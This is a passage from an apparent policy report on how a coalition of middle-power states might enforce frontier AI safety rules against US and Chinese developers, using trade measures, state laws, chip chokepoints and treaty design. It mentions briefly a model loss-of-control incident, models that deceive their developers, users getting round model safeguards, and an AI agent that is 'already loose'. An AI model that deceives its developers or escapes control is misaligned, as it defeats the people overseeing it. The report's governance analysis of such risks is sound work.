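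Since the Supreme Court's ruling, a coalition may have more warning than Brazil did in 2025. The Section 301 case against Brazil took a year from start to tariff. That time helps less if Washington already has a case open on another subject. On 1 December, Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) reported a plan for tariffs of 15 percent on the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, up to 20 percent on Singapore and up to 25 percent on India. The stated reason is excess manufacturing capacity, not AI. But USTR is considering higher rates for several partners if negotiations fail, and Washington could easily add AI rules to those negotiations.

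Visa bans have fewer drawbacks for Washington, and they target individuals. In December 2025, soon after the EU fined X, the State Department barred five people from entering the United States. They were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped create the EU's digital rules, and four campaigners against online abuse and disinformation. Such a ban has little effect on a government, but it could discourage the experts a testing institute needs, many of whom have studied or worked in California.

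Shield laws are in force for some subjects and only proposed for others. A 2010 law stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American free-speech protections. In 2025 Senator Bill Hagerty introduced a bill that would forbid many American companies from complying with an EU law on human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains. A similar law for AI could forbid a developer from giving test results to the EU.

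Shield laws, which forbid companies to comply with foreign sanctions, don't always work. The EU has had one since 1996, and in 2018 it invoked the law to tell European companies to ignore renewed American sanctions on Iran. Total, the French oil company, left Iran anyway because it had much more to lose in the United States. The effect of a shield law for AI would similarly depend on whether a developer feared its own government more than it valued the coalition's customers. The law also couldn't stop a coalition member from blocking the developer's service or refusing to buy it.

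The home government can also cut off the coalition's supply of AI. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concerns that users could get round their safeguards. *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) calls this the most aggressive federal intervention against a leading AI company so far. Anthropic had no way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June more than 100 approved American organisations and government agencies regained access to Mythos 5. The government officially lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but Slaughter and May notes that limits on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States.

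The US government used the directive to protect American security, not to punish foreign regulators. But its use means that a coalition's hospitals and banks could lose access to a model because of a decision in Washington, whether or not the coalition meant to exclude the developer.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects Washington to resist even a modest joint AI effort by other countries, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licences or using security ties to discourage countries from joining. It describes a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. Under the draft, members of Pax Silica, a US-led group for AI supply chains, may not also join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Nobody has confirmed that the letter was sent. Its wording could cover a safety coalition, but its immediate target seems to have been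 a Chinese organisation.

The newest threat came on 20 November 2026, when Trump said he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that built data centres abroad, though he hadn't yet told his staff, according to WPXI's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* points out that only Congress can impose taxes. If the plan went ahead, outside states would have fewer American data centres on their territory to inspect or restrict. Developers might also lose business in countries that require companies to store data locally, so many of them would probably oppose it.

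### China as a home state

China has the power to control its developers. Since August 2023 it has required companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China to follow content and security rules, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. But those rules don't cover a service that a Chinese company offers only abroad. An outside state that complained about such a service would be asking Beijing to extend its controls for the benefit of foreigners. Beijing's response would show whether it was unwilling to act or had not considered the problem.

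China also has broader shield laws than the United States. Its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. This could prevent DeepSeek from giving training records to a foreign safety regulator. Under rules from the same year, the commerce ministry can order companies not to obey foreign laws that it considers an improper extension of another country's power. A Chinese developer that did not want to comply with a request could therefore have a good legal reason to refuse.

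Chinese retaliation can be harder to identify than American retaliation, because officials often give another reason for it. In 2020, soon after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China imposed duties of about 80 percent on Australian barley, saying that Australia was subsidising its farmers and selling the grain too cheaply. China removed the duties in 2023, after relations improved. A coalition facing this kind of pressure would struggle to prove that it was retaliation, and some members might prefer to believe the official explanation.

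So far Beijing has had little need to defend its AI companies from Western regulators, because they earn little in Western markets. Chinese models have more room to grow in developing countries, so a coalition that included some of those countries would have more leverage over a Chinese developer than a purely European coalition would.

China has also started its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which opened in July 2026 with 29 founding members, according to Brookings. Kazakhstan belongs to it, signed the Pax Silica declaration and was among the launch signatories of the Call for Control. Countries like Kazakhstan could help a coalition reach both home governments, if Washington lets them stay in both groups.

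### Help from American states

A coalition can get some help in the United States even without a national law. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also prohibits materially false statements about those risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation, which is tiny for such companies. But California's attorney general can sue them in a local court, which avoids the obstacles to collecting a foreign fine.

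New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's biometric data law restricted Clearview AI's business more than the European fines had, which shows what a single US state can do. The state's newer AI rules are less relevant here. Slaughter and May's list of important state laws includes Illinois for regulating the use of AI in hiring.

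A coalition could use these laws by requiring developers to send it the safety documents they file in California. Any difference between the two versions would be a reason to investigate, and a false statement in the Californian version would break American law. Outside states could then have their concerns pursued inside the home state, but only on subjects that the state law covers. California counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, though it has a separate category for models that deceive their developer. The Medicare break-in might therefore not count.

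American states have limited freedom to make agreements with foreign governments, because the Constitution requires Congress to consent to some of them. But California successfully defended one such agreement. It linked its carbon market with Quebec's in 2014, the first Trump administration sued to break the link, and a federal court ruled for California in 2020. An agreement to exchange safety information should be easier to defend, provided that each side can leave and the state's confidentiality rules allow the exchange.

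The federal government is trying to weaken state AI laws. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14365 and the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, created to challenge such laws in court, remain in place after the November elections. A coalition that relied heavily on reports required by California law could lose them if the task force got that law struck down.

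### What the November 2026 elections may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The incomplete count in WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) has them ahead 256 to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January. Hashim (2026) judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation is now much more likely, although AI did not decide most people's votes.

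Congress will probably produce information about AI developers before it passes a law. Its committees can summon executives and demand documents, and The National Law Review reports that senior House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. If the committees publish what they learn, outside states could get evidence that they have no power to demand. The same article predicts that Congress will drop the idea of overriding state AI laws, so the California and New York rules are probably at greater risk from the courts than from Congress.

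A binding federal safety law is still a long way off. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. Some Republicans support tougher rules, though. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, has proposed new liability for AI developers, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opportunity to discuss global rules with the new Congress but expects it to take time, Uuk reports.

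The elections could also make retaliation more likely. The president can impose Section 301 tariffs without a vote in Congress, and Townhall argues that he should now prioritize such measures, starting with Europe's digital rules. USTR proposed the duty on Brazilian aircraft three weeks after the elections. Democrats might not object to retaliation either. A Democratic president signed the law against Europe's emissions charge in 2012, after members of both parties voted for it.

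## Could control of chips and chipmaking equipment be used to enforce the rules?

American AI developers depend on outside states for hardware, even though those states depend on the United States for AI models, trade and often military protection. TSMC makes most of the developers' chips in Taiwan, using Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, and South Korean companies supply most of the memory. Each of these stages is a chokepoint, a step controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. Several writers have proposed using these chokepoints to stop dangerous AI development or to bargain for access to the best models.

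### Who makes an AI chip

American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the chips with software that is also mainly American. TSMC then makes the processors. It coats a silicon disc with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, uses a lithography machine to project a circuit pattern onto the disc, and etches the pattern into the surface. It repeats these steps for each layer. A packaging plant then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor running.

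The finest patterns need light with a very short wavelength. ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and it builds about 70 a year, according to Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. Two German companies supply essential parts. Trumpf makes the lasers that heat droplets of tin until they give off the light, and Zeiss is the only source of the mirrors that direct it. Germany could therefore also stop EUV machine production.

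TSMC has around 60 percent of the market for contract chipmaking and more than 90 percent for the most advanced chips, according to Clingendael, a Dutch research institute. Japan leads in ultra-pure materials and some critical machinery, as the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* notes.

| Stage | Suppliers in outside states | Market share | Time to replace them (rough estimate) | Time before a cut-off reduces chip deliveries (rough estimate) |
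|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), with Zeiss and Trumpf (Germany) | 100% | 10 years or more | 1 to 2 years |
| Other equipment and materials | Tokyo Electron, JSR, Shin-Etsu and others (Japan) | About 90% of photoresist | 1 year for simple chemicals, several for the best photoresist and machines | A few months for materials, longer for machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | About 80% in 2025 | 2 to 4 years | 3 to 6 months |
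| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Over 90% of the most advanced chips | 4 to 5 years | 3 to 6 months |

ASML would be the hardest to replace. It began investing in EUV in the late 1990s, but chipmakers did not use the technology for mass production until about 2019. ASML's chief executive said in December 2024 that China was at least 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*. He had an interest in saying so, but the company's history suggests a similar figure.

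TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A rival without TSMC's engineers would probably take longer to build one. Memory chips are easier to replace because Micron, an American company, already makes the same kind of memory and would only have to expand.

Buyers can replace some restricted materials quickly. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export licensing for three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers kept their factories running and found Korean suppliers for much of their hydrogen fluoride within about a year, though they still relied on Japan for advanced photoresist. Japan removed the restrictions in 2023.

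### How soon a developer would notice

If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the ones it already had. Refusing to repair those machines would have an effect sooner. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), yields (the share of chips that work) at Chinese factories would decline within 12 to 18 months of losing ASML's maintenance.

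Even a complete halt in deliveries would leave a developer with the chips it already owns. A developer with 100,000 advanced chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier developer, in 29 days. If its next model needed five times as much computing, training would take 145 days on the same chips, and a later model needing 25 times as much as the first would take about two years. A cut-off would therefore delay the next model by a few months and might make the following one impractical, unless the developer could rent more chips from a cloud company.

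MIRI, an American institute that researches AI risk, points out that chips also wear out and become obsolete, so the stock of useful ones would gradually shrink. This decline matters for a rule meant to last a decade, but it would not stop an AI agent that is already loose or a model that a developer plans to release next month.

China's experience suggests what a longer cut-off achieves. It has never had an EUV machine, but SMIC, its largest chipmaker, was selling advanced chips by 2022, as AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes. SMIC used older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposed the same layer several times to get finer patterns. With this method, about 40 percent of the chips on each disc of silicon work, half the usual 80 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

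The restrictions have also helped ASML's future competitors. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. A cut-off aimed at the United States would give American companies the same reason to invest in replacements, and those companies would start from a much stronger position than Chinese suppliers did.

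### The Conjecture and ControlAI agreement

The most drastic plan comes from Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that work on AI safety. They propose a binding agreement among "middle powers" to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at all intellectual work. The plan doesn't assume that the United States or China would join at the start. It has four main parts:

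- Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
- A country that pursues dangerous AI research outside an agreed inspection system faces increasing penalties. These start with stricter export controls and go on to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
- Members agree in advance which research triggers which penalty, and all apply it together.
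- In extreme cases, members may claim a right to defend themselves before an attack.

When members apply penalties together, a developer's home state knows what will happen if it breaks the rules, and it cannot easily retaliate against just one member. The agreement would take effect only once members had at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population, which would limit their early costs.

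The population requirement is the harder one to meet. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together have about 11 percent of world GDP but less than 4 percent of world population. With the rest of the EU, they would have more than 20 percent of GDP but only about 8 percent of population. To meet the requirement, they would also need India or several other large countries, most of which have no chokepoint of their own.

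The plan is also meant to ban superintelligence, a much broader goal than enforcing a testing rule. A coalition could borrow the idea of fixed penalties without the ban, but a threat to isolate the US economy over a missing safety report would not be credible. The plan's designers accept that even when used to enforce the ban, complete isolation might fail if a superpower thought it was close to a decisive lead. They therefore want states to act early, when diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough.

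Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, says the plan is honest about what it would take to influence American developers from outside. He objects that members would have no way to back out and much to gain by defecting. If Japan stopped supplying American chipmakers, for example, a Korean company that kept supplying them could charge almost anything. He calls using chip leverage "economically suicidal", though he thinks countries might resort to it if AI made them desperate enough.

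MIRI's own proposal avoids many of these problems by putting the United States and China in charge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement under which the two governments would lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put large groups of chips under inspection. If both countries and their allies joined, outsiders would find it almost impossible to make the best chips. But such an agreement needs the consent of the governments that outside states are trying to influence.

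### The claim of pre-emptive self-defence

The Conjecture and ControlAI plan would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. The argument is that superintelligence could kill everyone or give one state permanent control over the rest, so a state that waited for an actual attack would respond too late.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers accept that a state may act first when an attack is about to happen. The traditional test, from a dispute between Britain and the United States in the 1840s, requires the need to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Using force to stop a training run would be hard to justify even under this broader reading, because a run may last for months, which leaves time for other measures, and nobody can reliably tell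 beforehand whether it will produce a superintelligence. Members also could not give themselves a right to use force against a non-member by writing it into their own agreement.

The practical objections are at least as serious. The most likely targets are nuclear powers, and a false alarm could start a war. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers will forcibly stop each other from racing to superintelligence. Whether or not the forecast is right about the United States and China, most outside states are far less able to deter a response. A coalition that claimed this right might also lose members that would have supported a simple ban on sales.

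### Chips in exchange for access

A milder idea is to keep supplying chips in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. This became more attractive in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. Judith Dada then suggested in *The Economist* that outside states pool strengths such as ASML's machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, and energy from Canada and Norway. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, comments that these individually fragile chokepoints might together support a serious negotiation, though such a coalition would be politically difficult to build.

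Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes how the bargain might work. The United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China. In exchange, the allies would demand the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused, they would offer chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought acknowledges that this threat is far outside what governments would now consider.

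The deal would also be hard to sustain. A United States that had developed superintelligence might no longer need its allies and could stop giving them access. Forethought suggests that allies demand a means of disabling American data centres if this happened, though no American government seems likely to agree. Forethought also suggests a less extreme safeguard, in which allies host developers' data centres at home in return for guaranteed access. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* proposes relying on several overlapping import deals and some less advanced domestic models.

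None of these deals would by itself make a frontier model safer. Allies could also ask for safety terms, such as test results before release or prompt reports of incidents, but they might have to accept worse access in return. Carrying out the threat to supply China would also work against safety by helping another group of frontier developers catch up.

### Who led the controls on China

The Dutch and Japanese restrictions on exports to China are the best evidence of how governments use these chokepoints. The United States led in both cases. It persuaded the Dutch government to block EUV sales in 2019. In October 2022 it restricted its own exports of 11 types of chipmaking equipment, then pressed allies to adopt similar rules. By the end of January 2023 it had reportedly reached a deal with both countries. The Netherlands issued controls on ASML's most advanced DUV machines that June. Japan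 restricted key equipment the same year, although some politicians and companies worried about lost sales and China's reaction, according to the MIT Center for International Studies.

The United States could make a strong threat in these talks. Its foreign direct product rule restricts goods made abroad with American technology or software, and in August 2020 it used the rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. SWP, a German foreign policy institute, explains that this barred Huawei from getting even chips with no American parts if the factory had used American equipment.

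Dylan, who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the talks. One American said "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". Another called the foreign direct product rule a "pistol on the table". The former American officials mostly said they had not used the rule sooner because they wanted to preserve the alliance. None cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

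The Dutch did benefit somewhat. The United States had restricted its own companies first, partly to win Dutch support, and Dutch licences let ASML continue some shipments into January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales of these DUV machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023. But both governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked some licences after American officials complained about how many machines were going to China.

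An article from Bond University concludes the opposite, that the Netherlands, not the United States, holds the most important lever. The 2023 talks can't fully settle this, because the Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from American customers. But the talks do show that Dutch control of ASML didn't leave the government free to decide on exports to a third country.

The Netherlands may soon lose more of its control over exports of chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban exports of DUV immersion machines to all of China. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extended its own rules to their companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Dutch government called this "unacceptable" in November. Congressional leaders still agreed in early December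 to attach the bill to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed it.

### American technology in Dutch machines

If the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling to American chipmakers, the US government could not use the foreign direct product rule to force the sales, because the rule only lets it forbid them. It could respond by withholding parts. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the EUV light source, without which ASML could not build EUV machines for anyone. Another subsidiary makes inspection tools in San Jose, and ASML builds the EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Dylan says the result of such a fight would be "mutually assured destruction at best".

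The rule would be a more direct obstacle to Forethought's threat to supply China, since Washington could forbid those exports. SWP reported in 2023 that American companies supplied 42 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment and almost all chip design tools. Suppliers could gradually replace American parts, and SWP warns that frequent use of the rule encourages them to do so. Replacing them might give outside states more freedom in ten years, but it wouldn't help them respond to a breach today.

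Dylan concludes that a state needs three things to use a chokepoint against a great power: an asset the other side can't easily replace, a smaller loss than the other side would suffer, and the ability to withstand escalation. ASML clearly provides only the first. A coalition that also included Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could do more damage to the United States and spread the losses among its members, but they would still be vulnerable to American pressure outside the chip industry.

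### Military protection and lost sales

Japan and South Korea host American troops, and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes South Korea as using its place in the AI supply chain and its alignment with Washington to bargain for industrial growth and security. South Korea would put that bargain at risk by joining an embargo. Taiwan would risk even more, because it could lose American help against an invasion.

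Brookings advises outside states not to use their chip industries to apply pressure, because this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It suggests making mutual dependence more visible, to give both sides a reason for restraint. That might discourage Washington from cutting off its allies, but it would do little to make a developer run a safety test.

The suppliers would lose money immediately. North American customers accounted for 70 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024, or about $63 billion. Taiwan would risk those sales to enforce a rule that, in the earlier example, costs a developer $1 billion a year. Much of the $63 billion comes from phones and ordinary computers, so a ban on AI chips alone would cost Taiwan less, but probably still far more than $1 billion a year.

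ASML could not count on China to make up for lost American business. China's share of its revenue fell from 33 percent in 2025 to 19 percent in the first nine months of 2026. According to IO+, ASML's finance chief has warned that a full ban on servicing machines in China could reduce the company's total revenue by 14 to 15 percent.

### A general cut-off and a single breach

The Dutch company ASML sells chipmaking machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to cloud companies such as Microsoft, which rent computing power to OpenAI. If the Netherlands blocked exports of these machines because OpenAI had skipped a test, the shortage would also affect Anthropic, carmakers and hospitals, whether or not they had broken any rule. A developer that had followed the coalition's rules would have less reason to keep following them if it lost its chips too.

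Governments can instead forbid sales to one named buyer, as the United States did with Huawei. The first restrictions, in May 2019, only partly worked because foreign suppliers replaced American ones. A stricter rule in August 2020 seriously damaged Huawei, but the company survived. A coalition would have a harder task, because it would need Nvidia and the American cloud companies to stop serving an American developer, and the US government could order them to ignore the coalition.

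Taiwan would have more control over a developer that orders chips of its own design. Google, for instance, designs AI processors that TSMC makes, and Taiwan could block those orders without blocking Nvidia's. But Google could still buy Nvidia's chips, and the block would also hurt Anthropic, which uses Google's processors, even if only Google had broken the rules.

A coalition acting against a Chinese developer could expect American support, but it would have less left to withhold, because China already can't buy EUV machines or the best DUV machines. Refusing to service China's older machines would hurt SMIC and its many customers long before it affected a developer like DeepSeek. It would also confirm China's suspicion that safety was an excuse for holding back its industry. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, warns that using export controls for purely strategic purposes undermines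 the international agreements that restrict dangerous goods.

Collecting information would be a safer way for a coalition to use its place in the supply chain. Taiwan and South Korea could require their chip and memory makers to report large orders and name the final buyer if they knew it. MIRI's plan relies on similar tracking of new chips. If a developer claimed to have no large training run under way but had just ordered another 100,000 processors from TSMC, the coalition would know to ask what they were for.

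## What keeps a small coalition together, and what breaks it?

Enforcing the rules burdens every member of a coalition. A member's consumers may lose a product, its exporters may face tariffs, and its regulators spend money on tests. If the developer then makes its model safer everywhere, countries that didn't help enforce the rules get the same protection. Economists call this free riding, and it gives each member a reason to let the others do the work. A member may also leave because the developer's home government threatens it or offers it something better.

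### An invented coalition of five

Suppose five states each gain 10 from a safer model if at least four of them enforce the rule, and each enforcer gives up 2 to do so. (These numbers are invented.) If all five enforce, each ends up with 8. A state that quits while the other four keep enforcing still gets the full benefit and gives up nothing, so it ends up with 10 instead of 8.

Four members is the smallest coalition that works, so if one leaves, all five states lose the benefit. A member that leaves loses its own net benefit of 8, which discourages free riding. But a home government could wipe out the five states' combined net benefit of 42 by paying one member slightly more than 8 to leave. A tariff that cost that member more than 8 would have the same effect.

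The coalition may also never form. A state that enforces alone loses 2 and gains nothing, and each state would rather be the fifth one, which benefits without enforcing.

Countries are most tempted to free ride on rules about security and training, because those rules also benefit countries that refuse to join. A safety filter that works only for users in the coalition does little for countries outside it.

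### Barrett's small treaties

Governments face the same temptation over pollution. No authority can force a state to sign an environmental treaty or stop it from withdrawing, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does at least as well inside as outside. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two models to work out how much such treaties can achieve.

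In the first model, members choose the pollution cuts that are best for the group, and every other country does what is best for itself. A treaty is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. In a simple version with ten identical countries, each unit cut is worth 1 to every country, and a country that cuts q units pays q²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit. Each member of a group of k countries counts the benefit to all k, so it cuts k units.

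| Members of the treaty | Net gain to each member | Net gain to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

With ten countries, a three-member treaty barely holds, and a four-member treaty loses a member. Each country's payoff is 9.5 with no treaty and 50 if all ten cooperate. The three-member treaty achieves only about 12 percent of that improvement.

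Under other assumptions more countries join, but mainly when they gain little from cooperating. In Barrett's second model, countries deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a defector by polluting more. This also hurts the punishers, so they are tempted to forgive, and the defector knows it. Barrett concluded from both models that treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

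The pollution model's limit of three members does not predict the size of an AI coalition, because each extra member adds some benefit in that model, whereas a developer's choice is closer to all or nothing. The developer complies once the market it could lose is large enough. Barrett also treats countries as identical, while members of an AI coalition would have markets of different sizes. If the EU provides most of the coalition's market, Norway can leave without changing the developer's decision, so it has good reason to free ride unless membership brings it something else. The second model applies more directly, because excluding a developer hurts the coalition's own customers, who will press their governments to relent.

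### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed penalizing countries that stay out. In *Climate Clubs* (2015) he modelled 15 regions that could join a club with a minimum carbon price. Members would charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not the goods were carbon-intensive.

Nordhaus tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no club that made more than minimal emissions cuts was stable. With a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few percent brought in all or nearly all the regions. At $100 a tonne, even a 10 percent tariff left many outside, because joining cost more than the tariff did. The penalty has to grow with the cost of following the rule, much as it does for a developer deciding whether to comply.

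Several assumptions in Nordhaus's climate club model fail for a coalition of outside states. In the model, a small tariff makes members slightly richer, because foreign sellers bear part of it and members' governments keep the revenue. But a coalition that excludes a frontier AI developer loses a product its own companies use. Nordhaus also left out retaliation and proposed changing trade law to forbid it, but no such change protects states that regulate AI. Climate club members can also compare their carbon prices easily because each is a single number, while governments still disagree about what counts as adequate AI testing.

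His club could also include the largest polluters, and it grew more attractive as they joined. An AI coalition would start without the United States and China, and its penalties would do little to persuade them to join. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that even in climate policy, trade restrictions strong enough to work may not be credible or legitimate.

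Nordhaus's idea is more useful against free riding by other outside states. A coalition could reserve some benefits for members, such as detailed test results or a share of the fines. Access to shared computing could be another. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, proposes that the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and others pool AI research and computing, and that the EU open its planned €20 billion supercomputing centres to partners that pay a fair share. The proposal is meant to help them catch up with American and Chinese developers. But if partners had to enforce the safety rules to use the computers, a state that stopped enforcing would lose something it could not easily replace.

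### How the Montreal Protocol treated outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best real example of a treaty that used trade to stop free riding. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out could have kept making CFCs cheaply and selling them to everyone else.

The Montreal Protocol closed off most CFC trade between members and non-members. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members later also stopped importing non-members' refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

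As membership in the Montreal Protocol grew, non-members had fewer places to buy CFCs or sell products containing them. South Korea, which exported many such products, joined in 1992, and researchers usually cite the treaty's limits on trade with non-members as a main reason. Funding also helped. In 1990 members agreed on a fund of up to $240 million over three years for developing countries' costs. Part of the money was conditional on China and India joining, which both did. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty.

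It is hard to say how much the trade limits contributed to this success, because manufacturers were developing substitutes and the United States, the largest producer, wanted the treaty. The American government estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the country even if it acted alone. The limits worked on other countries that might have undercut the treaty. They are therefore good evidence that a coalition could discourage free riding by a country like Switzerland, but weak evidence that it could make the US government regulate OpenAI.

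### Thresholds, and the price of a decisive vote

If an agreement takes effect only once enough states have joined, no state risks having to enforce it alone. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Conjecture and ControlAI would use a threshold based on world GDP and population.

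The developer's profit in the members' markets is a better measure than either of whether a coalition can enforce a safety rule. In the earlier example, the threat of exclusion was enough to enforce a rule that cost the developer $1 billion if the members' markets produced about 6 percent of its worldwide profit. A coalition could wait until it reached that share and then bring all its members' laws into effect on the same day, so that none of them would bear the burden of enforcement before it could work.

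The last state a coalition needs can hold out for concessions. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change required ratification by industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, which accounted for about 36 percent, refused to ratify, so the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which accounted for about 17 percent. In May 2004 the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November.

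A coalition could reduce this bargaining power by admitting more states than it needs, perhaps enough to account for 8 percent of the developer's profit when 6 percent would be sufficient. A small member could then leave without ending enforcement. But states would again be tempted to free ride, so the coalition also needs benefits that a state loses when it leaves.

Leaving was too easy under the Kyoto Protocol. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, when its emissions were far above its target, and its environment minister said that withdrawing would save the country the roughly C$14 billion it would cost to meet the target. Barrett argued in 2008 that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, because if members can leave without penalty, punishing them for breaches only encourages them to leave. An AI coalition could require a year's notice and withhold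 confidential test results from a departing member. Very heavy exit penalties would be a mistake, because they would deter undecided states from joining.

Barrett recommended breaking the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. The same approach would suit AI. Sharing incident reports takes little effort and works better with many members, so dozens of states could join an agreement to do it. A smaller group could make the harder promise to exclude a developer.

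### Compensating the member that suffers most

A home government will probably concentrate its retaliation on the member most likely to give in. Suppose a coalition has the minimum four members, each gaining 8, and the home government imposes a tariff that costs one of them 11. That member loses 3 by staying, so it would do better to leave. If the other three each pay it 2, it gains 3 by staying, and they still gain 6 each.

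Each of the four states gains 8 from enforcement, so without compensation the coalition breaks when retaliation costs one member more than 8. If the members fully share the cost, the coalition can hold until the cost reaches 32, their combined gain. The home government would then have to do four times as much damage to break the coalition, which would usually cost its own importers more as well.

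Members also have to keep their promise to compensate during a crisis. Once tariffs take effect, a finance minister in an unaffected country may find reasons to delay payment, and the target knows this beforehand. Members could pay into a fund when they join and agree on a formula for payouts, such as half of an exporter's lost sales for the first year. Payouts would need a cap, because lost sales are easy to exaggerate. Fines from developers could replenish the fund, though the coalition could not count on them early on.

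Money would also do little for a country that depends on American troops, such as South Korea. A coalition may be more stable if it asks such a country for evaluators and test results, and has other members take the measures most likely to provoke Washington.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

Members can also promise to retaliate together. The EU wrote such a promise into law in 2023 with its Anti-Coercion Instrument. The European Parliament's *Economic coercion by third countries* explains that the law applies when another country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to push the EU or a member state into a particular choice. An American tariff meant to make the Commission drop a case against OpenAI would fit this description well.

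The Commission first examines the case, then the member states' governments vote on whether coercion is taking place. The EU then tries to settle the dispute through talks. If these fail, it can respond with higher duties, import or export licences, and restrictions on services, investment or public procurement, according to IEU Monitoring (2023). According to the official statement on EUR-Lex (2023), the instrument works through deterrence, with countermeasures as a last resort.

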